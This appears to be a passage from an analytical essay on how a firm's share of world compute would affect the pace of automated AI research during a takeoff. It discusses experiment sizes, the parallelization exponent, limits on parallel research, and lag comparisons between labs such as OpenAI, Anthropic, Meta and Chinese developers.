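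The compute version supports treating experiments as fixed in size. A firm with a small share can then run fewer of them, but researchers can largely make up the difference. The near-frontier version describes own-scale experiments, which researchers cannot replace, but the number a firm can run does not depend on s. The near-frontier result is therefore worse for a takeoff in general, but it gives less reason to expect a 10% firm to fall far behind a hypothetical 100% firm.

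### How much compute did past innovations need?

The compute that researchers used for successful ideas is more direct evidence of the size of experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. All of them contributed to Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

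Many of the 36 innovations needed very little compute. The experiments behind the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. However, developers needed many chips at once to test some of these nine.

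Barnett then asked how many innovations could have been developed under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The experiments in his data also grew, with the number of operations rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than negligible compute. If that continued, the median experiment in 2028 would use 10^24 operations, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A firm with 10% of world compute, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, could run 640 projects of that size at once if it gave 40% of its compute to experiments. Each would take about 12 days at peak speed (10^24 / 10^18 = 10^6 seconds), or a month at 40% of peak. A firm with a smaller share could run fewer projects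 at once but could still run each one.

Barnett's results mostly support the fixed-size case, with two qualifications. First, the experiments are not really fixed in size, since their compute has grown 2.5-fold a year, though this is slower than the growth of about 4.1-fold a year for training runs of notable models. Second, published papers leave out failed ideas and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in a large model. Barnett treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because they could have used less.

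Size may matter most in the confirmation work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods to find out where a decade of efficiency gains had come from. Most changes gave modest gains that did not vary with size. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level that requires a larger run. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a gain of about 350-fold.

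Small tests can therefore greatly understate the value of an idea, and Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might look worse than the old ones until someone tries them in a large model. This supports own-scale experiments, and world-scale ones for any method whose advantage appears only in the largest runs. But the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it heroic. The Transformer was also far ahead in the small runs, so a researcher with little compute would have had good reason to keep it.

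The opposite mistake, trusting an idea that works only in small tests, may hurt firms more. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. A firm with millions of automated researchers would produce many such ideas and would need larger experiments to weed them out.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

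Studies from 2026 suggest that researchers can learn more from small models than they usually do, if they test them thoroughly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow. They used models of 4–34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. The results depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each model size. Hyperparameters are settings, such as learning rate, that researchers choose before training. With 4 combinations, they found no pattern. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and with 256 it predicted accurately.

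All this tuning takes little compute because training compute rises with the square of model size when data grow in proportion. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. With the compute for a handful of billion-parameter runs, Lourie and colleagues settled where a Transformer's normalization layers should go, a question that had occupied the field for nearly three years. A firm with many automated researchers and few chips could do a lot of this work, since it takes much more of the researchers' attention than compute.

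The method is less reliable when researchers extrapolate far beyond their data, because small errors in the fit grow. Lourie and colleagues also restrict their claims to changes in the model, because a change in the training data can break the link between a model's error and its abilities. That is a serious gap if, as Epoch AI suspects, much of recent software progress has come from better data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a partial remedy. In tests of 23 recipes for preparing data, small changes in training settings could reverse the recipes' ranking in small models. But when researchers trained the small models with reduced learning rates, the relative results agreed well with those of large, fully tuned runs.

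Other results show how easily a small experiment can mislead. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based dataset worked better than 24 for models with 35 million parameters, but 24 worked better at 80 million. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned an image classifier on a small benchmark and then moved to a larger one. Blending pairs of training images had reduced accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the small benchmark but raised it by 0.77 on the large one. The agent kept its old settings until a person prompted it to recheck them. The larger benchmark also had ten times as many image categories, so model size may not have caused the reversal. Even so, an automated laboratory could repeat the agent's mistake thousands of times.

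If compute rises with the square of model size, a 10% firm's largest model has √0.1 ≈ 32% as many parameters as the largest the whole world could train. That gap is a factor of about 3.2, which is smaller than the factor of about eight over which Lourie and colleagues extrapolated successfully, from 34 million parameters to 268 million. Their models were tiny, though, so extrapolation may be less accurate at the frontier. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research (2026)* also notes that small runs alone cannot establish whether their results carry over to large ones, so a firm has to check with some larger runs. Each firm can make those checks at its own scale, so a 10% firm can run as many of them as a 30% firm.

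## Why would a tenfold cut in compute slow research less than tenfold?

A firm with a tenth of the world's compute can run a tenth as many automated researchers and a tenth as many fixed-size experiments. It will still make more than a tenth of the progress if its smaller workforce loses a smaller share of its effort to duplicated work, coordination and waiting for earlier steps to finish (the parallelization penalty).

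### Where the parallelization penalty comes from

The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double the factory's output. Doubling a laboratory's inputs may not double its progress, because making the same discovery twice is worth hardly more than making it once.

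An invented example shows how much work can be duplicated. Suppose 1,000 ideas are worth testing this month, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. On average, 100 researchers will test 95 different ideas, 1,000 will test 632, and 10,000 will test practically all of them. A cut from 10,000 researchers to 1,000 therefore leaves 63% of the month's results. A cut from 1,000 to 100 leaves only 15%, because 1,000 researchers duplicate much less of each other's work than 10,000 do.

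A real laboratory would assign the ideas instead of leaving them to chance, but it would then have to coordinate its researchers. They need to make plans that don't overlap, read one another's results, move towards whatever looks promising and fit the finished pieces together. Copies of one AI system could do much of this faster than people. But Trammell points out that their biases are highly correlated, so many copies may think of the same ideas and overlook the same alternatives.

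The third loss comes from steps that must happen in order. Suppose a project takes 30 days with the whole world's compute. Twenty of those days go to steps that each need the result of the one before, and the other 10 go to work that researchers can divide freely. A firm with a tenth of the compute still needs 20 days for the sequential steps but 100 for the rest, so the project takes 120 days, or four times as long.

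SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch* describes a small test in which running experiments in parallel used extra compute. An AI agent repeatedly edited a script that trains a language model, ran it, and looked for changes that lowered the model's error. With 16 chips, the agent took about 8 hours to reach a result that took about 72 hours in a simulated run on one chip, so 16 times the hardware made the work about nine times as fast. The agent used about 128 chip-hours instead of 72 because it started 10–13 experiments at once and could not use the result of one to choose the next. SkyPilot has an interest in the result because it makes software for running jobs on many machines, but the loss is about what one would expect from running experiments side by side.

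### From the penalty to a relative pace

The parallelization exponent λ summarizes all three losses in one number. If twice the research effort gives 2^λ times the pace, then half the effort gives 2^(−λ) times the pace. With λ = 0.5, each halving leaves about 71%. A tenfold cut is equivalent to about 3.32 halvings, because 2^3.32 ≈ 10, and it leaves 0.71^3.32 ≈ 0.32 of the pace. For any share s, the same reasoning gives

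**relative pace = s^λ**

This is the factor in the basic equation. The table gives its value for the three firms, where 1 is the pace at s = 1 with the same software level.

| Share s | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

At λ = 0.7, a research step that would take a month with all the world's compute takes five months (1 / 0.20) at a firm with 10% of it. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so the slowdown equals the cut in compute. Above 1, the slowdown is larger than the cut. At λ = 1.4, for example, the firm works at 4% of the pace and takes 25 times as long.

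The SkyPilot test corresponds to an exponent λ of about 0.79, since 16^0.79 ≈ 9. If that held over a tenfold range, a firm with a tenth of the compute would keep 0.1^0.79 ≈ 16% of the pace. But one test with 16 chips is weak evidence about millions, and λ can vary with the range. In the idea-picking example, λ is about 0.20 for the cut from 10,000 researchers to 1,000 and about 0.82 for the cut from 1,000 to 100. A single λ is a convenient approximation to a penalty that probably grows with the size of the workforce.

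### When experiments shrink too

The basic equation has only one research input, labour. A modeller who adds experiments has to decide how a smaller compute share affects each of them. Suppose the pace depends on research labour L to the power a and on experiment compute K to the power b:

pace ∝ L^a · K^b

A firm with share s has sL researchers and sK of experiment compute, so its pace changes by a factor of s^a · s^b:

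**relative pace = s^(a + b)**

It is easy to apply the cut to labour alone, because the parallelization penalty is usually described in terms of researchers. Take a = b = 0.4:

- labour alone: 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.40
- labour and experiments: 0.1^(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.1^0.8 ≈ 0.16

Someone who forgets the experiments would expect research to take 2.5 times as long, when the model in fact implies 6.3 times.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use two versions of this model. Both give labour and experiment compute weights of 0.5 each and set the penalty exponent λ to 0.6. Their main equation applies the penalty to both inputs together, (L^0.5 · K^0.5)^0.6, so a and b are each 0.3 and the 10% firm keeps 0.1^0.6 ≈ 25% of the pace. When they estimate how much full automation would initially speed up research, they apply the penalty only to researchers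 working in parallel. This leaves a at 0.3 but raises b to 0.5, so the firm keeps 0.1^0.8 ≈ 16%. In either version, the mistake of counting only the cut in labour would give 0.1^0.3 ≈ 50%.

The choice between them depends on whether running more experiments in parallel has diminishing returns, as adding researchers does. In the SkyPilot test, a single agent with 16 times the hardware worked less than 16 times as fast, which suggests some penalty on experiments too, though not necessarily as large as the one on researchers.

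In the second version, it also matters whether a firm runs many copies or fast ones. Davidson and Houlden calculate that 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8-fold, while researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5-fold. Faster thinking avoids the parallelization penalty because each step in a sequence takes less time. A firm that has to cut its research labour tenfold therefore keeps 0.1^0.3 ≈ 50% of labour's contribution if it runs fewer copies and 0.1^0.5 ≈ 32% if it runs slower ones, ignoring the extra compute per unit of work that faster copies need.

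How easily researchers can replace experiments matters less here than one might expect. As *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* describes, the debate over compute bottlenecks has turned on the value of ρ in the constant-elasticity formula. But if a firm has a fraction s of both inputs, s comes out of the formula whatever ρ is:

[α · (sK)^ρ + (1 − α) · (sL)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s · [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

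The combined research input falls to a fraction s of its original level, and with a penalty exponent λ on that input, the pace falls to s^λ. Davidson's calculation of the compute ceiling has no such penalty, so a tenth of both inputs gave exactly a tenth of the pace. As long as K is raw compute, this comparison doesn't depend on which of Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates of the elasticity is right.

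If K instead counts own-scale experiments, which do not depend on s, only labour falls, and the 0.40 that was a mistake above is correct. A mixture falls in between. If fixed-size and own-scale experiments each get half the weight on experiments, and a = b = 0.4, the exponent on s is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the 10% firm keeps about 25% of the pace.

The direct evidence on b consists of guesses. Davidson and Houlden report that the AI 2027 forecasters asked AI researchers what would happen if they had a tenth of their compute, and the researchers thought their progress would be 40% slower. If they keep 60% of their pace, b is about 0.22 (0.1^0.22 ≈ 0.60), which is lower than the value in either of Davidson and Houlden's versions. The researchers may have been accounting for ways they would adapt, such as running smaller experiments.

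*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes that a new AI system tends to raise research output by less than it raises people's productivity on their own tasks, because labour accounts for only a fraction of research tasks. A penalty measured on researchers' work alone must therefore be multiplied by labour's weight to estimate a, as Davidson and Houlden do when they get 0.3 from 0.6 × 0.5.

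### Where the values of λ come from

None of the usual values for the exponent comes from measuring how fast an AI laboratory works with different numbers of researchers. Jones's growth model added the exponent to the equation, but it describes a whole economy and gives no value for AI research. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used 0.7, which other forecasters have borrowed. Davidson and Houlden later chose 0.6 and wrote in a footnote that they knew of no good evidence about the value.

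Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for p, the product of λ and labour's weight. A reader who mistook this for a range of λ would conclude that the 10% firm keeps between 25% and 71% of the pace. If labour's weight stays at 0.5, the range of p corresponds to λ between 0.3 and 1.2, and the firm keeps between 6% and 50%. Davidson and Houlden's simulations draw p at random as a single number, so they may not have meant to imply any particular range for λ.

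The one attempt to estimate λ from data puts it above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) study computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measure research input by the number of papers published in each field, taken from the academic database OpenAlex, and research output by estimates of how quickly better software has reduced the compute needed for a given result. They then estimate the exponents with Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

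Taken literally, λ = 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress 2^1.40 ≈ 2.6 times as fast. This could happen in a small team, where a second specialist makes the first more useful. It is much less plausible for a laboratory adding its second million copies of the same AI system. Ho and Whitfill themselves call an exponent above 1 unrealistic and say their data are too limited to estimate the separate exponents well, although they hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable.

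The trouble is that steady growth reveals the ratio and almost nothing else. Let R be research input, so that software grows at the rate δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If that rate is constant, the growth of R^λ must exactly offset the growth of A^β. With g_R and g_A for the growth rates of research input and software, this means

λ · g_R = β · g_A, or λ/β = g_A / g_R

Ho and Whitfill's second method applies this equation to figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Experiment compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at about 1.1. With their weight of 0.67 on compute, research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, so λ/β is 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96. This method estimates only the ratio, so λ = 0.5 with β = 0.52 fits the figures, and so does λ = 1.4 with β = 1.47. A firm with a tenth of the world's compute would move at 32% of the pace under the first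 pair and 4% under the second.

The estimates from paper counts have the same problem, because Ho and Whitfill have only one average rate of software progress for each field, not a record of how the rate changed over time. Their value for λ therefore probably depends heavily on the range of exponents they started from. Better evidence on λ/β would help settle whether software progress can accelerate without more compute, but it would not show how much a small firm slows down.

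Rising compute can also inflate the estimate of λ. Paper counts are a proxy for labour and leave out experiment compute, which was also growing. At OpenAI, the continuous growth rate of experiment compute was 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53 times that of staff. If the true exponents on labour and compute were a = b = 0.4, someone who looked only at staff would attribute the effect of both inputs to labour and find an exponent of 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.53 ≈ 1.01. The right exponent for a cut in compute share would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because the cut reduces both inputs by the same proportion.

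Counting papers causes other errors. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let a layer of a model pass its input forward alongside its output. Language models depend on them, but computer vision research contributed much to the idea, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind it. Counting all vision papers too would add much research that never helped language models. These errors could make the estimates too high or too low.

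λ also affects how quickly progress accelerates when a developer's share never changes. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings of A. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the last, that is about 17 months. With λ = 0.5 and β lowered to 0.36 to keep the ratio the same, each doubling would take 91% as long as the last. The tenfold acceleration would need about 24 doublings and 44 months.

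A total exponent between 0.5 and 0.8 seems the most reasonable guess for the effect of a firm's compute share. This range covers both of Davidson and Houlden's versions, and also the sum of their labour exponent and the researchers' guess about compute (0.3 + 0.22 = 0.52). With 10% of the compute, a firm would do research at 32% of the full pace if the exponent is 0.5, and at 16% if it is 0.8.

### What if there is a limit to parallel research?

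With any constant λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments. The objection matters little when a laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, but it matters more in a takeoff, which could add millions.

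Trammell's solution is to add another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of the tools and methods that let a laboratory divide research, run the parts at the same time and combine the results. His example from current practice is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate their work on one project. Progress depends on raw research inputs or on parallelization technology, whichever is scarcer. If R is the raw research input and P is the most that current tools can put to use, the effective input E is

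**E = min(R, P)**

Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version with a gradual limit, which combines research input with the software level A in a constant-elasticity formula with ρ below zero. At a given A, extra research input helps less and less and cannot push the pace past a ceiling. The ceiling rises as software improves. The more negative ρ is, the closer the formula comes to the sharp limit above.

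To see what a limit does to a firm's compute share, suppose that all the world's compute could run 30 million automated researchers, which is in the middle of the 15–45 million range from the token calculation. Suppose also that current tools can keep only 5 million busy, a number invented for the example. With λ = 0.5:

| Share s | Researchers available | Researchers usefully employed | Pace with the limit | Pace without it |
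|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 million | 5 million | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 9 million | 5 million | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 6 million | 5 million | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 3 million | 3 million | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Compute beyond a share of 5 / 30 ≈ 17% adds nothing to the pace. The 10% firm is only slightly slower, at (3/5)^0.5 ≈ 0.77 of the full pace, because most of the researchers it lacks would have had nothing useful to do. If its software improves by a factor of 5/3 and the limit stays the same, it can run 5 million researchers, and all four developers then go at the same pace.

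The limit on parallelization will probably rise, since better AI should also be better at organizing research. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual model holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

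The basic equation can express these cases if P rises in proportion to A^φ, where φ is the speed at which the limit rises relative to software. In a software-only takeoff, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion to A. If φ = 1, the limit rises as fast as they do. If φ is smaller, their number eventually exceeds the limit, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to A^(λφ − β). With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and no limit, the growth rate would rise by about 15% with each doubling of A (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). With the limit, it rises by only about 6% at φ = 0.8 (2^0.08 ≈ 1.06) and stops rising at φ = 0.67. None of these exponents contains s, so once every firm has reached the limit, extra compute no longer helps any of them run more useful researchers.

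Trammell supports the limit with argument and examples but doesn't estimate where it lies. He thinks parallelization technology usually improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of research inputs was the larger constraint. If so, historical data contain little information about the limit, because laboratories seldom reached it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see when additional agents start mainly duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The fixed period matters because the problem gets harder over a longer one, which separately slows progress.

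### Could automated researchers raise the limit?

The limit may be high because AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. Trammell accepts that new copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects a large one-time gain from replacing human teams, but points out that the limit would still be finite. Davidson and Houlden think copies could also exchange their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, instead of written messages. They guess that better coordination might be worth a factor of 3–10. In the example above, a tenfold gain would raise the limit from 5 million researchers to 50 million. That is more than the whole world could run, so the gap between large and small firms would return in full.

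A firm at the limit could also use its compute to improve its researchers instead of adding more. Trammell notes that AI systems could develop better judgement about which research to pursue, and that developers could make their copies think less alike. A firm could also run each copy faster. In the table, a firm with 30% of world compute gains nothing over one with 20% because every researcher works at a fixed speed and quality. If the larger firm used its spare compute to run copies faster, it would regain some of its lead, though each token would take more compute.

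Training time is harder to avoid. Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity within a finite time unless the time needed for each pass through the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Adding researchers does not by itself shorten a training run, but more efficient software lets a firm train a model of the same ability in less time, if it gives up some of the possible gain in capability. Davidson and Houlden test this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. On their median guess, the pace doubles after five doublings of software efficiency, and halving the training time takes the equivalent of one more. This requirement changes their estimated chances of very fast progress by about two percentage points or less. That suggests retraining alone would not stop a takeoff, although the calculation assumes that developers can keep shortening training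 runs.

Chan and colleagues suggest that continuing to improve one model after its initial training could also help work around limited compute, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. They also cite Trammell's work as a reason to doubt that the usual equations hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

Even a firm with 10% of world compute, with its 1.5–4.5 million automated researchers, could be close to the point where adding more researchers does little. The exponent a would then be near zero for that firm and all larger ones, and compute share would matter mainly through experiments. With b = 0.4, a tenfold cut in compute would leave about 40% of the pace if experiments are fixed in size, and closer to 100% if they are mostly own-scale or if the chain of steps within them already limits the pace.

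## Do labs with less compute make slower progress today?

AI labs differ widely in compute, so comparing them gives a rough test of how strongly progress depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest match, because they build similar products and rent nearly all their chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

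If the two labs differed only in compute and had equally good software, Anthropic's pace relative to OpenAI's would be 0.4^λ:

- with λ = 1: 0.4^1 = 0.40
- with λ = 0.5: 0.4^0.5 ≈ 0.63

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table shows the highest-scoring model each firm had released by each date, using an edition of Epoch AI's scores that runs to June 2026.

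| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4, 125.8 | Claude 2, 119.4 | 6.5 |
| End of 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 134.3 | 8.4 |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.6 | 5.1 |
| Mid-June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose each point on the index stands for the same proportional rise in effective compute. OpenAI's best score rose by 28.9 points over 2024 and 2025. Anthropic would have gained about 12 points at 40% of that pace and about 18 at 63%, but it gained 30.3. Taken at face value, this would mean that λ is about zero and that compute makes no difference to the pace of progress.

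Errors in the scores probably don't explain this. Most scores have an uncertainty range of nine or ten points, which might account for the difference between 18 and 30 but hardly the one between 12 and 30. The cloud bills may also exaggerate the gap in compute. Many of Anthropic's chips are relatively cheap, and according to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, over 70% of OpenAI's 1.9. But even with 70% of OpenAI's compute, Anthropic should have been somewhat slower, and it was slightly faster.

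The two firms also divide their compute differently. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, of which at least $1.20 billion, or about half, went to training, research and internal use. In the first half of 2026, it was at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion, or at least 66%. If OpenAI still gave half its compute to research, and Anthropic had 70% as much compute in total, Anthropic's research compute would be 0.7 × 0.66 / 0.5 ≈ 92% of OpenAI's. That may help explain why the gap nearly closed in 2026, but it doesn't explain 2025, when Anthropic's split was still close to OpenAI's.

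### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other comparisons also show that more compute doesn't always bring a higher score. xAI, now SpaceXAI, trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than seven times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, though both figures are speculative. Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 that April, below the 139.7 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January.

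Meta then hired researchers from its rivals at enormous salaries and made frontier AI a higher priority. A year after Llama 4, its Muse Spark scored 154.6, a gain of 21.5 points, while the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's frontier lab may also have received more compute, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from compute and how much from people and management.

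The Chinese developers have much less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. If Chinese labs moved at 10–32% of the American pace, as the simple reading implies for λ between 1 and 0.5, they would have fallen years behind by now.

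Most leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. It had measured a slightly smaller gap of three months, or 7 points, in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

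The size of the lag depends on how it is measured and which benchmarks are used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The four-month lag is backward-looking, since it counts the time since closed models had the same score. The forward-looking gap is about seven months, the time needed to gain the missing 8 points at 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Even eight months is a small lag for a tenfold difference in compute.

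### Why λ drops out of a steady lag

The simple reading would be flawed even if the labs shared nothing, because the factor 0.4^λ compares two labs at the same software level. A lab that has had less compute for years will have less advanced software, so its next improvements are easier to find. This offsets its smaller research effort, so it can progress as fast as the leader while staying behind.

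OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. A lab with 40% as much therefore has today what OpenAI had about eight months ago (0.4 × 4^0.66 ≈ 1). If the smaller lab also has the staff OpenAI had then, and uses everything in the same way, it will now make the discoveries OpenAI made eight months ago. For a lab with a fraction q of the leader's compute, the lag in years is

**lag = ln(1/q) / ln 4**

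The formula contains neither λ nor β, so as long as compute keeps growing steadily, the parallelization penalty affects how fast both labs advance but not how many months separate them. The ratio of their software levels settles at q^(λ/β). Even a perfect measurement of that ratio would therefore give only λ/β, not λ or β separately, as with the earlier estimates from steady growth.

The next table compares this expected lag with the observed lag, which is the time between each lab's best model as of mid-June 2026 and the earlier OpenAI model that scored at least as high. The compute ratios are for the end of 2025. Z.ai's ratio is an upper bound based on spending.

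| Lab | Compute relative to OpenAI | Expected lag | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 91% | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Anthropic | 68% | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Meta | 57% | 5 months | 4 months |
| xAI | 35% | 9 months | 8 months |
| Z.ai | under 5% | over 2 years | 6 months |

The agreement for the four American labs looks stronger than it is, because their relative positions change over time. Google DeepMind was ahead of OpenAI in November 2025, but by mid-June it had gone almost four months without releasing a better model. Grok 4 was only about three months behind OpenAI when xAI released it in July 2025. Still, the table gives some reason to think that compute matters, which the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic alone did not.

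These lags would not apply in a software-only takeoff, in which the stock of chips is fixed. A firm with 40% of the leader's compute could not reach the leader's earlier level by waiting eight months. It would have to make the same software improvements with less compute throughout, and λ would determine how long that took.

### How labs learn from one another

Z.ai was six months behind rather than more than two years, most likely because it did not have to discover everything itself. Epoch AI gives examples of how quickly ideas spread. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. A lab that knows a method works can skip much of the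 search, even if the inventor publishes few details.

Staff take ideas with them when they change jobs, though *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* describes this as a slow and costly way for closed labs to learn from each other. Knowledge spreads faster among Chinese developers, most of whom publish their models' weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits this openness with helping Chinese labs innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

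A lab can also train its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model. It guesses that the practice cuts the compute a lab needs by a factor of several, but less than ten, and that the savings shrink as the new model gets smaller. Even if the practice were equivalent to five times as much compute for every purpose, Z.ai's expected lag would fall only to about a year (0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and ln 4 / ln 4 = 1).

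Epoch AI also doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because leading labs learn from smaller ones too. This is a fair reason to doubt that copying lets a lab overtake the leader, but copying can still keep it close behind. Suppose a lab discovers nothing, learns each of the leader's methods after four months, and then needs three months to train a model with it. It will be seven months behind in methods whatever the value of λ. Its models would be weaker if it had only enough compute for small training runs, but training on the leader's outputs could make up part of the difference.

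Leads at the top are also short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In a takeoff, the leader might stop selling access to its best model and stop publishing, and the AI systems doing its research would not leave for a competitor. Rivals would then have far less to copy, and the gaps between labs should widen.

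Copying also makes it hard to separate software progress from training compute, which the index combines. In principle, if two models have the same score, the one trained with less compute must come from the lab with better software. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026 after about 9.7 × 10^24 training operations. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, or 6.8 times as many. At its earlier rate of progress, OpenAI's software would have become about 2.2 times as efficient in those eight and a half months. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's software would be about three times as efficient as OpenAI's (6.8 / 2.2 ≈ 3.1), even though DeepSeek has much less compute for research.

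DeepSeek's own research probably did not put it so far ahead. The estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong, DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, and if it trained on a competitor's outputs, its compute total leaves out the compute used to develop that competitor's model. Any value of λ calculated from such pairs would contain all these errors.

### The part human researchers play

Human researchers need little compute except to run experiments. They still did most of the research in 2024 and 2025, so a lab could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring well.

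The comparison therefore mainly tests the exponent on experiments, b, and leaves out most of the effect of having fewer automated researchers. Take the earlier example of a = b = 0.4, and two labs with equally good software:

- as many researchers, 40% of the experiment compute: 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.69 of the pace
- 40% of both, as under full automation: 0.4^0.8 ≈ 0.48

Equal staff would also shorten the steady lag. If compute and staff grew at continuous rates of 1.3 and 0.85 a year, as they did at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, the smaller lab's software would be about five months behind instead of eight (ln 2.5 / (1.3 + 0.85) ≈ 0.43 years).

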